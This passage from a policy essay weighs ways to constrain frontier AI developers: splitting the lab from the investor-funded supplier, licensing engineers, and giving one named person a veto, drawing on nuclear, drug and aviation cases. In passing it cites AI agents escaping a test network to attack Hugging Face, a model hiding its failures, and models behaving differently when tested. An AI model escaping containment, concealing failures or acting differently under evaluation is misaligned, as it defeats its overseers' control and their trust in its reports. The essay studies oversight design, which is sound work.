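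Together, the studies make it likely that some owners' incentives affect patient care. They provide little evidence about the effects of ownership bans, because states generally let companies own hospitals and nursing homes, and the researchers mostly studied places where no ban applied. In a doctor's practice, a ban might prevent the same harm, investors might get around it by contract, or the practice might close for lack of money.

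A direct test would compare patient safety in similar practices with and without an enforced ban on investor control. No published study seems to have done this. Oregon may make one possible, because its law already covers new management contracts but won't cover many older ones until 2029.

Private equity is also an imperfect comparison for AI investors. Private equity firms often buy whole companies with borrowed money and plan to sell them within several years. Amazon has a minority stake in Anthropic and doesn't need to sell it within that time.

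### A developer divided in two

A legislature could apply the medical model to a frontier developer by splitting it into two companies, a laboratory and a supplier. The laboratory would employ the researchers, hold the models' weights and make every safety-critical decision, from starting a training run to reporting an incident. Qualified members would own the laboratory and vote on the most serious decisions. The supplier would raise money from investors, provide the data centres, sell access to the models the laboratory approved, and keep the profits.

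| Question | Rule | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the members? | The existing members nominate them and a public regulator approves them | The supplier choosing friendly members |
| Who pays them? | The supplier pays a fixed sum, agreed years ahead; members own no shares in it | Members profiting from each launch |
| Who dismisses them? | An independent panel, for dishonesty, incompetence or neglect | The supplier removing anyone who refuses a launch |
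| Who can end the contract? | Either company, but the supplier must keep providing computing during a long notice period | The supplier cutting off a laboratory that says no |

Anthropic's trust insulates the directors who oversee the business, whereas this arrangement would insulate the people who make decisions about each model. Someone would still have to define who is qualified, a problem that licensing AI engineers would need to solve.

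California's list suggests that the laboratory would need to control more than training and release. The supplier could promise customers a model by 1 March and make the laboratory answer for any delay. It could also provide very little computing for safety tests, even while providing plenty for training. The laboratory would therefore need the final say over launch dates in contracts and over the budget for testing.

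The supplier runs the data centres and may be the first to notice that an agent is attacking someone, so it should be able to halt a run without the laboratory's consent, but only the laboratory should be able to restart it. A supplier could also halt runs to punish a laboratory that had refused a launch. A regulator would have to decide whether a halt was a response to an emergency or a threat against the laboratory, sometimes after hearing only the supplier's account.

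### The cost of computing

Doctors can often buy a clinic with a bank loan, and a law firm has to pay for little more than offices and salaries. The members of an AI laboratory could not pay for their own data centres. If 200 members split the cost of a $10 billion data centre, each would owe $50 million, and Anthropic's computing commitments equal the cost of about 90 such data centres.

The laboratory would therefore depend on its supplier from the start. California objected when Carbon Health's practices could borrow from only one lender, but a laboratory might have only a few possible suppliers and need years to switch between them. Even small practices give up control when they need money. Abelowitz, for example, took on his investors because the pandemic had strained his clinics' finances.

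Investors might also withhold funding. DLA Piper warns that lenders may see medical practices as riskier if management companies lose the right to choose a departing owner's successor. AI involves far larger sums, and investors would have much more at risk if a laboratory could hold back a finished model for a year.

But investors do finance companies whose main decisions they don't control. Amazon and Google put billions into Anthropic without ordinary voting rights, and drug companies raise money for medicines that a regulator may reject. These examples weaken the objection that a laboratory would struggle to raise capital if investors didn't control it, but they don't remove it. Anthropic's founders own large stakes, so its investors know that the people in charge want the company to succeed commercially. Drug companies choose their own research, and the regulator judges the result against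 published standards. The laboratory's members would control the research without having a stake in the profits or a published standard to meet. Investors would probably ask for the right to replace the members if the laboratory missed its targets, which is how Carbon Health's investors kept control of its clinics.

The objection is weaker against a narrower rule that keeps the company intact but lets a protected person stop certain decisions. Investors would have to price in the risk of delay, but they could leave the rest of the business to managers who share their interest in profit.

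### Patients, clients and everyone else

Keeping investors out of a doctor's decisions works because she already owes her loyalty to her patient, who can ask questions, seek a second opinion, complain to the medical board or sue. A lawyer's independence likewise serves the client, even one the public has good reason to dislike.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a patient is its customer, but loyalty to customers could make the developer less safe. A company that buys a model to find software flaws wants the strongest version as soon as possible. The people with the most reason to want a delay may be those treated at a hospital that someone later attacks with the model. They have no contract with the developer, and nobody can identify them in advance.

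The members would therefore need a written duty to the public, which is harder to apply than a doctor's duty. Specialists who disagree about a tumour can check how similar patients fared, but researchers who disagree about a model that might escape human control have few past cases to consult. Members could sincerely disagree about an early release, as OpenAI's directors could. Removing the investors would not settle that disagreement, although no member would gain money from winning it.

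Enforcement would be difficult too. A patient usually knows who treated her and can complain if something goes wrong, but people have no reason to complain about an AI model that has not yet harmed them. A regulator would therefore need access to the laboratory's evidence and the power to discipline its members before a disaster.

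## Should AI engineers be licensed?

A legislature could reserve some of a frontier developer's work for people with a revocable licence, even if investors stayed in charge of the company. American states already do this with the engineers who design bridges and dams. A narrow version looks most useful for AI, in which one licensed engineer would have to direct and approve each dangerous piece of work, such as the environment where a developer tests its agents. Licensing everyone who builds AI would be much harder and would do little to help an engineer refuse an order.

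### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most detailed case for licences in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She argues that harmful AI comes from engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. She would require anyone who builds commercial AI products to hold a licence. A new federal board would issue the licences and decide what counts as AI engineering. Training a model would count, but the board would decide whether collecting the data or testing the model does. She would exempt academic researchers and open-source contributors because, like doctors doing laboratory research, they are not offering a service to the public.

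That exemption could leave a large gap at a frontier developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in internal tests, which OpenAI could have described as research. To cover such tests, the board would have to define the profession by how dangerous the work is rather than by whether the result is for sale.

Applicants would take accredited courses, with compulsory teaching in safety, security and ethics, and then prove their competence. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical standards. Sharma would model these on the diagnostic manual that American psychiatrists use, which took thousands of experts six years of drafting, field tests and public comment. An engineer who broke the standards could face a fine, limits on her work or the loss of her licence.

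Third parties could also sue the engineer. Courts once rejected most claims against professionals by people who had no contract with them, but gradually allowed some, including claims against accountants. Sharma wants AI engineers to owe third parties the same duty. In the earlier example, the logistics company whose network the agents damaged could not sue the developer's directors for breaching their fiduciary duties, but under Sharma's proposal it could sue the engineer who carelessly designed the test. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors, so the engineer would probably worry more about losing her licence than her savings.

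In return, engineers would get a defence called customary care. A jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that a whole industry is careless, but in a malpractice case it must defer to experts on what competent members of the profession do. An engineer may even follow a minority view if responsible authorities support it. Sharma thinks this is fair because AI systems behave unpredictably even when careful people build them.

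This defence is a problem because a few competing companies employ many of the people whose habits would become the custom. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, the company replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. In a malpractice case, evidence that every laboratory also ran its tests in the same way could be an almost complete defence. The board's written standards would therefore have to be stricter than what developers already do.

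### Refusing an employer

Sharma's main argument for licensing individuals is that it would give them grounds for refusal that managers must respect. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if she would have to treat them negligently. Similarly, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to publish them. The company would also have its own reason not to publish them, since it would be paying for the insurance. An engineer who resigned could take her licence to a competitor or start her own company.

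Some critics reply that boards and executives decide what to build, so engineers are the wrong people to regulate. Sharma (2023) answers in *Setting a Higher Bar* that a hospital's board also sets the budget, but cannot cut it so far that doctors have to commit malpractice.

How well licensing works depends on how clear the standard is. Suppose the test engineer who finds on Saturday that a model hides its failures is licensed and refuses to approve Monday's launch. If a written standard forbids launching such a model, any colleague who approves it in his place risks her own licence. If the standard is vague, the chief executive needs only one licensed engineer who honestly disagrees with the test engineer, and she will be easier to find if the board licenses many people. She may also be protected if she took the care that is customary in the profession.

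A licence also does not protect its holder's job. Doctors have been licensed for more than a century, yet several states still saw a need to limit investors' control over medical practices. The engineer's refusal could not stop the launch unless the law required his approval, as some statutes do for particular safety posts.

### How engineering licences work

Each American state licenses its own engineers, but the requirements are similar. A candidate needs an accredited four-year degree and four years of experience under a licensed engineer, and must pass two exams. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, explains the system in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

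A licensed engineer approves a plan by stamping it with her seal, which makes her personally accountable for the work. She may stamp it only if she was in responsible charge of the project, meaning that she controlled the engineering decisions by making them or supervising the people who did. Checking the finished plan for errors is not enough.

Sharma illustrates the point with the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. By her account, an engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he was not managing, and assumed that the colleague in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

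The industrial exemption frees most engineers employed by manufacturers from these rules. Many states extend it to utilities. The NTSB counted 34 states in which a utility could do engineering work that affected public safety without a licensed engineer's approval. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which campaigns against exemptions, counts 16 states that exempt public utilities, but says 53 states and territories have some kind of exemption.

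If a state licensed AI engineers but kept its usual exemption for employees who design their employer's products, probably nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic would need a licence.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

On 13 September 2018 a crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing a cast-iron gas main for the utility Columbia Gas. Pressure regulators in the area reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound before it reached homes. They relied on sensing lines, small pipes that detected the pressure in the main. These lines were still attached to the old main when the crew disconnected it. As the pressure in the disused pipe fell, the regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into the neighbourhood. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent another 22 people to hospital.

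The crew had followed its instructions, but the plans did not mention the sensing lines. The field engineer who wrote the plans had not checked the records that showed the lines, and he knew little about what would happen if the regulators lost them. He held a certificate for engineers in training and did not yet have enough experience to take the licensing exam. He also thought the department that maintained the regulators did not need to review the project.

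Two licensed managers reviewed and signed off the project. Neither was in responsible charge, and nobody had to seal the plans because Massachusetts exempted utilities. A construction leader knew that the lines had to be moved and had emailed the regulator department about it, but he still signed three reviews of a project that left out that step.

Columbia Gas therefore had licensed engineers on the project, but none had to understand and direct all of it. In *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), issued two months after the explosions, the NTSB concluded that a review by every department together with a licensed engineer's seal would probably have caught the omission. That conclusion is about both changes combined, and an engineer who sealed the plans after consulting the same incomplete records might have missed the lines too.

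The agency also asked the federal pipeline regulator to require equipment that prevents excess pressure even if an operator makes a mistake or a part fails. Such equipment would protect people regardless of who had signed the plans.

In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its exemption for all public utility work. The state responded in less than seven weeks with a narrower change. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas* (2018) requires an engineer's seal only on gas companies' plans for work that could pose a material risk to public safety. The state's regulator completed the detailed rules in September 2021, according to ACEC/MA, which represents engineering companies. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Use of Professional Engineers for Gas Utility Work* requires the engineers to have sufficient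 knowledge of natural gas facilities in addition to a licence.

Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, also now requires seals only on risky, complex projects, such as those that change the pressure in a system. It told investigators that sealing every standard job would cause long delays.

A legislature could likewise require a frontier developer to get a seal on its plan for testing agents that can break into computers, but not on every change to a chatbot's tone. OpenAI has not said publicly who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required a seal, investigators would at least know whom to ask.

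### The software exam that almost nobody took

American engineers have tried to license people who write software. From 1993, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, worked with the IEEE Computer Society to develop software engineering as a profession, according to *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (2002). *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* explains that interest in licences grew because companies were putting more software into systems that could hurt people when they failed.

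In May 1999 ACM's council voted to oppose licensing, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Most members of an advisory panel feared that the public would take ACM's support for licensing as a sign that engineers knew how to make software safe, when they did not. Some hoped that starting to license people would help the field mature. The council thought the possible harm outweighed any benefit, and in 2000 ACM left the joint work.

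The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), two IEEE bodies and the Texas engineering board went on to develop a national licensing exam in software engineering, according to the NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The exam was first offered in 2013. In 2018 NCEES, the council that runs the licensing exams, announced that it would drop this one after April 2019. Only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings.

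IEEE-USA partly blamed the low numbers on a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, which covered subjects many good software engineers had not studied. The industrial exemption probably mattered more, because few employers needed a licensed software engineer and the licence brought its holder little benefit for months of study. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence about a compulsory licence, but they suggest that AI engineers are unlikely to form a licensed profession unless the law requires it.

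### Is there enough knowledge to examine?

Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has considered treating software developers as professionals, doubts that AI engineers are ready for this, because the field is young and its members do not agree on standards. Sharma replies that these are reasons to start, since forming a profession would force engineers to work out what good practice is. Some of ACM's advisers had made the same argument about software, and the council rejected it.

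Her other replies are more convincing. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work, and a profession can forbid the worst practices long before it agrees on the best ones. Sharma complains that people build models without understanding basic statistics, which an exam could easily test.

Security expert Bruce Schneier, who commented on a draft of her article, wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of the idea but was not sure it was feasible.

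Whether engineers at a frontier developer should be licensed depends on which decision the licence covers. Engineers had good reason to know about the danger in the Merrimack Valley, because a nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso in 1977, and a licensing exam could have included it. But researchers have not settled how to train a model that may be trying to deceive its makers, so an examiner could not fairly mark a question about that.

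But much of what went wrong in 2026 involved older, better understood problems, similar to those security engineers have dealt with for decades. OpenAI's staff failed to keep agents inside a test network, ran tests without the monitors they might have relied on, and misread early signs of trouble. A licensing exam for people who run dangerous tests could cover these problems now, and the board could add questions about training as researchers learn more.

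### Protecting the public or the profession

Licensed workers have often used licences to keep competitors out, and Sharma accepts much of this criticism. American cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training, on average, as emergency medical technicians. State medical boards, often short of staff and money, have punished too few bad doctors, and the doctors who control them have restricted entry to the profession. Sharma would give the AI board enough money and make its disciplinary process transparent. She would also appoint members of the public, and suggests that the board could have equal numbers of practising and non-practising AI engineers. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards and take action against rules that served only to limit competition.

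The cost of licences would matter little to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but it could matter to a start-up with five engineers. This is another reason to require a licence only for dangerous work.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage. Many of the people best qualified to write the standards are employees of the developers and own shares in them. Outsiders would have less reason to favour the companies, but they might need those employees to explain the technology.

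### Who would seal a model?

So many people work on a frontier model that no one could check everything the others did. Sharma would apply the Hyatt rule, so whoever gave final approval would answer for every part of the work, from the training data to the safety tests, and investigators could identify who was responsible. But responsible charge requires control over the decisions, and in a large developer perhaps only the chief executive or the head of research has that much control. A safety manager who signs a report just before launch is in much the same position as Columbia Gas's two licensed managers.

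One engineer could more realistically take charge of a single test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether 500 agents can break into a copy of a bank's network. The engineer checks that the copy has no route to the internet and that the monitors are running, decides which signs of trouble will end the test, and puts her seal on the plan. If the agents escape through a route that the plan left open, the licensing board asks whether a competent engineer would have found it. If a manager opened the route later without telling her, the law could penalise him for running a test that no licensed engineer had approved.

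### Work done abroad or by AI systems

A developer could move the work to a country that did not require a licence. States partly avoid this problem with structures. An engineer in another country can design a bridge for Boston, but someone with a Massachusetts licence has to seal the plans. Congress could likewise forbid companies to sell a model in the United States unless a licensed engineer had approved it.

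A rule about sales would not reach internal tests abroad, and agents running in a foreign data centre can attack an American company as easily as agents in Texas. The rule also would not stop foreign developers from publishing weights that anyone can download. Any national rule has these limits, but licensing may be easier to avoid than a rule about data centres, since engineers can move abroad faster than a company can build new data centres.

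AI systems raise a different difficulty, because they cannot hold a licence and have no livelihood to lose. Developers already use current models to help build the next ones. A law that reserved all AI engineering for licensed people would forbid much of this work, unless it treated the models as assistants. Responsible charge could allow models to assist, since it covers decisions that other people make under the engineer's control. Sharma points out that malpractice law already applies to large teams with some unlicensed members.

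But the engineer would have to understand the models' work well enough to correct it. If agents rewrite part of a training system overnight and she reads only their summary, she does not control the engineering decisions. She should refuse to seal the result until she, or someone she supervises, has checked the changes. The agents could then finish this work only as fast as licensed engineers and the people they supervise could check it, and a competitor without this rule could get ahead.

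## What happens when the law gives one named person a veto?

A licensed AI engineer could block a launch only if the law required her approval. Three other industries have similar rules. A licensed operator must be at the controls of an American nuclear reactor, a "Qualified Person" must certify every batch of medicine made in the European Union, and some employees of American aircraft manufacturers approve designs on the regulator's behalf. The Qualified Person has the strongest position, because no batch can be sold until she signs and she has a written specification for when to refuse. Reactor operators at Davis-Besse and certifiers at Boeing also had legal authority, but they did not stop work that investigators later judged unsafe. AI model releases currently lack most of the conditions that make the Qualified Person's veto effective.

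### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators, who work a reactor's controls, and senior operators, who also direct other operators. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires candidates to pass a medical examination, a written exam and an operating test, and to have practised at the controls or on a simulator. Every year, licensed operators rehearse emergencies such as a loss of coolant and take an operating test.

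The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* requires a licensed person at the controls, and a senior operator in the control room, whenever the reactor is running. The person at the controls must know about and consent to any use of other equipment that could change the reactor's power. An industry standard that the NRC endorses also gives operators the authority to shut the reactor down if they judge its safety is in jeopardy.

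The NRC can revoke an operator's licence if she breaks its rules or does anything it considers a hazard to the plant, and a wilful violation can be a crime. But the licence also depends heavily on her employer. The plant must ask the NRC to examine her and show that it needs her, and it may write the exam itself, subject to NRC approval. Her licence expires if she leaves or the plant dismisses her, and she would have to qualify again through her next employer, whereas the AI engineer in Sharma's proposal could take her licence to a competitor.

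Federal law makes up for some of this. The Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who report safety violations or refuse to take part in them. A dismissed operator can complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can fine the plant, but these remedies come after she has left the control room.

Her authority also has a limit in emergencies. A plant may depart from its licence conditions when it must do so immediately to protect the public, as long as at least a senior operator approves. The NRC's draft guidance, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), explained that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available. These staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. There is a case for this, since an emergency director may see more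 of the plant than control room staff do, but it means that an unlicensed manager can take over the decision when the danger is greatest.

Newer rules for commercial reactors, also in the eCFR, allow "generally licensed" operators at some plants, but plants that depend on human action to limit an accident must still designate senior operators.

### The Qualified Person

*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. A Qualified Person normally needs a four-year university course in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years' experience testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer.

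Before a batch goes on sale, she must certify in a register that the factory made and checked it as required by law and by the marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval of the medicine. Because the regulator has already judged whether the drug is worth its side effects, she only has to decide whether the batch matches what was approved. If each tablet should contain 50 milligrams of the drug and tests find 70, she can refuse the batch without having to win an argument about the company's strategy.

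No one person can watch every step of making a medicine. The European Commission (2015) revised its guidance on certification partly because supply chains had changed and member states had interpreted the rules inconsistently. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the Qualified Person must personally ensure that certain duties are fulfilled but may delegate the work for 21 others. She may rely on the company's quality systems for those if she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". An engineer who seals the plans of a large project also cannot personally check every part of the work.

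If she neglects her duties, the national authorities can discipline her, and they may suspend her as soon as proceedings begin. Her employer must give her the facilities she needs and must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. The directive's articles on the role do not forbid the company to dismiss her, but a company that did so to release a batch would have to tell the regulator that it had replaced her. Inspectors may enter the factory at any time and read the register.

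The European design does not require the Qualified Person to be independent of the owner. An owner with the right qualifications may hold the post himself and certify batches he profits from selling. The legislators evidently expected a precise specification, a register and inspections to restrain him.

The EU is replacing the 2001 directive, and the European Parliament has given the reform its final approval, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says the conditions for becoming a Qualified Person move to an annex but bring no "real relief". The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives member states 24 months to apply the new directive after it enters into force.

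It is hard to measure how much the signature adds to safety, because European factories also have inspections, laboratory tests and recalls. The public record covers the failures of such systems much better than their successes, since a batch that a Qualified Person rejects rarely becomes news.

### Aviation's two posts

American airlines must name an accountable executive under a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2015 and extended to some aircraft manufacturers in 2024. This person must have final authority over the operations that the FAA has authorised, control the money and staff for them, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety. The accountable executive does not have to pass an exam and is often the chief executive.

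An accountable executive can't blame someone else for refusing to pay for a repair. This avoids holding a head of safety responsible for a launch she could not stop, but it gives control of safety to someone who also answers to the board for profits. It also gives nobody inside the company a veto over the chief executive.

The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees decide whether parts of a design meet its rules. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company building it. Under an older system, the FAA appointed many of these certifiers individually and they dealt with it directly. From 2009, an authorisation let Boeing select and manage its own certifiers under procedures the FAA had approved. These certifiers needed suitable engineering experience but no personal licence for the role, and they could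 lose their delegated authority if they did the job badly.

| Post | Decision reserved | What the person can lose | Protection from the employer | What the regulator can do if the company overrules the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reactor operator | Directing the people at the reactor's controls | The licence; fines or prosecution for some violations | A ban on retaliation | Fine the plant, order it to shut down or suspend its licence |
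| Qualified Person | Certifying each batch | The right to certify | Facilities for the job; notice to the regulator of an unexpected replacement | Withdraw the batch or suspend the factory's authorisation |
| Accountable executive | Final authority over authorised operations | The job; the rule sets no separate personal penalty | None against the board | Act against the company's certificate |
| Delegated aircraft certifier | Finding that part of a design meets FAA rules | The delegated authority | Since 2020, a ban on interference by supervisors | Penalise the interference or take the decision back |

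### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in a tube that carried a control rod through the lid, and the acid had eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, roughly a third of an inch thick, still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun losing coolant, and the operators would have had to rely on emergency systems.

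Licensed operators had run the plant throughout the years of corrosion, which had left many signs. From 1999, rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors so often that staff were eventually changing them every other day. Staff also repeatedly had to clean acid off the air coolers. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, they photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid but had not removed them all when the plant restarted.

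The operators had a written standard, but it did not help them much. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, but it allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. The measured leakage stayed below that limit, so the plant appeared from its instruments to be within its limits. Staff blamed the acid on leaking flanges, a familiar and less serious problem.

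The company's own investigation concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required, so staff came to accept the plant's worsening condition. They dealt with symptoms, replacing filters without finding out what was clogging them. An NRC task force judged that the damage had been preventable and that both the company and the agency had failed to follow up on experience at other plants. The main problem was that nobody put together the clues that different departments held and took them to the control room, rather than that managers overruled operators who wanted to shut down.

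*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, citing research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. Davis-Besse also had the formal safeguards. NRC rules call for quality-assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

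The regulator also hesitated. After engineers found dangerous cracks in similar tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants in August 2001 to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down, but the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had made that decision largely to limit the company's financial losses, and that it had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act.

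An operator who wanted to stop the reactor in 2001 would therefore have needed better evidence than the regulator had, and would have had to explain the lost revenue if she was wrong. A reactor keeps running until somebody intervenes, whereas a batch of medicine stays in the warehouse until a Qualified Person approves it. When unsure, both the operator and the Qualified Person tend to leave things as they are, which keeps the public safe only in the Qualified Person's case.

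The personal penalties that followed were for misleading the NRC. Prosecutors charged two employees and a consultant over statements about earlier inspections of the lid. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the consultant. The company paid a $5.45 million NRC fine and another $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both crashes behind the shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. Congress's investigation also looked at the Boeing employees who had certified the aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

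Boeing wanted pilots who already flew older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required that training. According to the 2020 report of the House transportation committee, a 2013 Boeing memo warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The memo suggested using the name MCAS only inside the company and describing the software to others as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests agreed.

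The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the delegated certifiers knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail about four times as far, and key FAA officials did not know about the change.

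These certifiers, unlike the operators at Davis-Besse, had important facts that the regulator lacked. Investigators gave several reasons why the certifiers didn't use those facts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the certifiers who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities found signs of such pressure on the MAX programme and said the certifiers needed more direct contact with FAA engineers. The managers who set the certifiers' pay and assigned their work also had a delivery schedule to meet.

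The survey covered certifiers across Boeing, so it can't prove that fear kept any particular certifier silent about MCAS. Some certifiers may have believed that pilots would react within a few seconds, as Boeing's safety analysis assumed. If so, protecting them from dismissal would not have been enough, because someone outside the programme would still have had to challenge that assumption.

A certifier who took an unwelcome finding to the FAA could not be sure of its support. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

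Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new certifier that a manufacturer selects, and it assigns its own safety advisers to stay in contact with certifiers. Supervisors at companies that build large aircraft can face civil penalties for interfering with a certifier's work. The law also strengthened protection for manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

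An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit, but that managers could still punish certifiers through pay or layoff rankings. A ban on interference works better against a manager who orders a certifier to sign than against one who gives the certifier a smaller raise nine months later.

The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. After the second crash, it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in the other weeks. A company that overrules its certifiers therefore risks slower deliveries, which matter to its managers even if they care little about the certifiers.

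### Could someone certify an AI model?

Suppose the law required a Qualified Person's signature before a frontier developer released a model. In the earlier example of the model that hides its failures, the head of safety is now the Qualified Person, and on Saturday she declines to sign for Monday's launch. She doesn't need to persuade the chief executive, because the model stays unreleased unless she signs. If he dismisses her on Sunday, the company must tell the regulator at once and find another Qualified Person to sign.

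The head of safety would still need a written standard to justify her refusal. Developers write their own standards and can weaken them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, or leave them unfinished, as OpenAI did before it released Astra. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not only by what is customary. They cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat without a working radio, although few tugboats carried one. This argument could help someone who sues after a disaster, but the head of safety could not use a general standard of reasonable care to determine which results count as a fail.

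Without a clear test, the chief executive could look for a second signatory with a more relaxed view. A medicine manufacturer may employ several Qualified Persons, but they would all compare the 70-milligram tablet with the same specification. An AI regulator could already write such a specification for some matters, such as how securely the developer stores the model's weights or whether its monitors are working. It could not yet write a reliable one for whether the model will pursue goals of its own.

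Good information is also harder to get. Kierans and colleagues note that checking the safety of frontier models falls largely to the developers themselves or to outside evaluators who test the final product. A law could give the signatory access to every test result and to the engineers who ran the tests, but she could know everything the company knows and still be unable to certify much. Testing a few tablets reveals a good deal about the rest of a well-mixed batch, while a week of tests may reveal much less about a model that millions of people will use with new tools. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

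Time is the easiest condition to provide for a model release. A finished model does not degrade in storage, though it may lose its commercial lead if a competitor launches first. The law could set a minimum period between the last safety test and the launch, so that the signatory could read the results without missing a deadline.

She would have no such period once agents were running, as they were in the attack on Hugging Face. That situation is closer to a reactor's control room, where a trained person is always on duty and has practised shutting the reactor down. Davis-Besse suggests that she would also need a rule to stop when in doubt, such as an automatic halt whenever the monitors fail or an agent contacts an outside system without permission.

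The largest gap is the lack of a suitable regulator. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so none could withhold approval from a company that had dismissed its signatory. The closest existing arrangement is the California attorney general's oversight of OpenAI's safety committee, but his office lacks a large staff of AI engineers who could judge whether the committee was right about a model. The FAA and the NRC employed specialists, some of whom saw the danger, but their managers still gave way to the companies. An AI regulator would need the expertise to understand a signatory's refusal and enough independence to uphold it even if it cost the developer billions of dollars.

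## Do personal penalties change what senior managers do?

Because British financial regulators cannot approve every risky decision, they also hold named managers responsible for parts of a bank, and can fine or ban those who run them carelessly. Since 2016 this regime has made it clearer who is responsible for what. But regulators have rarely punished anyone under it, and their fines look small next to what a frontier developer's executives could gain from an early launch. Bans, and pay that a company can take back, would deter executives more. Even these might not restrain a founder with billions of dollars in shares, whose caution would depend mostly on how much a disaster would lower the share price.

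### The British regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) replaced a system under which most senior bankers escaped punishment after the 2008 financial crisis. It began with banks and now covers most British financial firms. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* lists its three parts as the senior managers rules, the certification rules and the conduct rules.

Senior managers hold a bank's top posts, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. A regulator has to approve each of them before they start. The bank also sends the regulator a statement of responsibilities for each manager and a map of how the statements fit together. If customers lose access to their money, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area.

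Under the duty of responsibility, regulators can penalise a manager if the bank breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally voted to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it dropped that plan and put the burden of proof on the regulators.

Certification covers people below senior managers who could still cause significant harm, such as traders. Their employer, not the regulator, must confirm every year that they are fit for the job. The conduct rules set basic standards for almost all staff, such as integrity and reasonable care. Senior managers have extra rules. One of these, which overlaps with the duty of responsibility, requires them to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the regulator's requirements.

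The regime makes a senior manager responsible for an area and exposes her to penalties for running it badly, but it does not protect her if she refuses to proceed. A chief executive can still dismiss a head of technology who delays a project, although the bank must tell the regulator that she has left.

### The TSB migration

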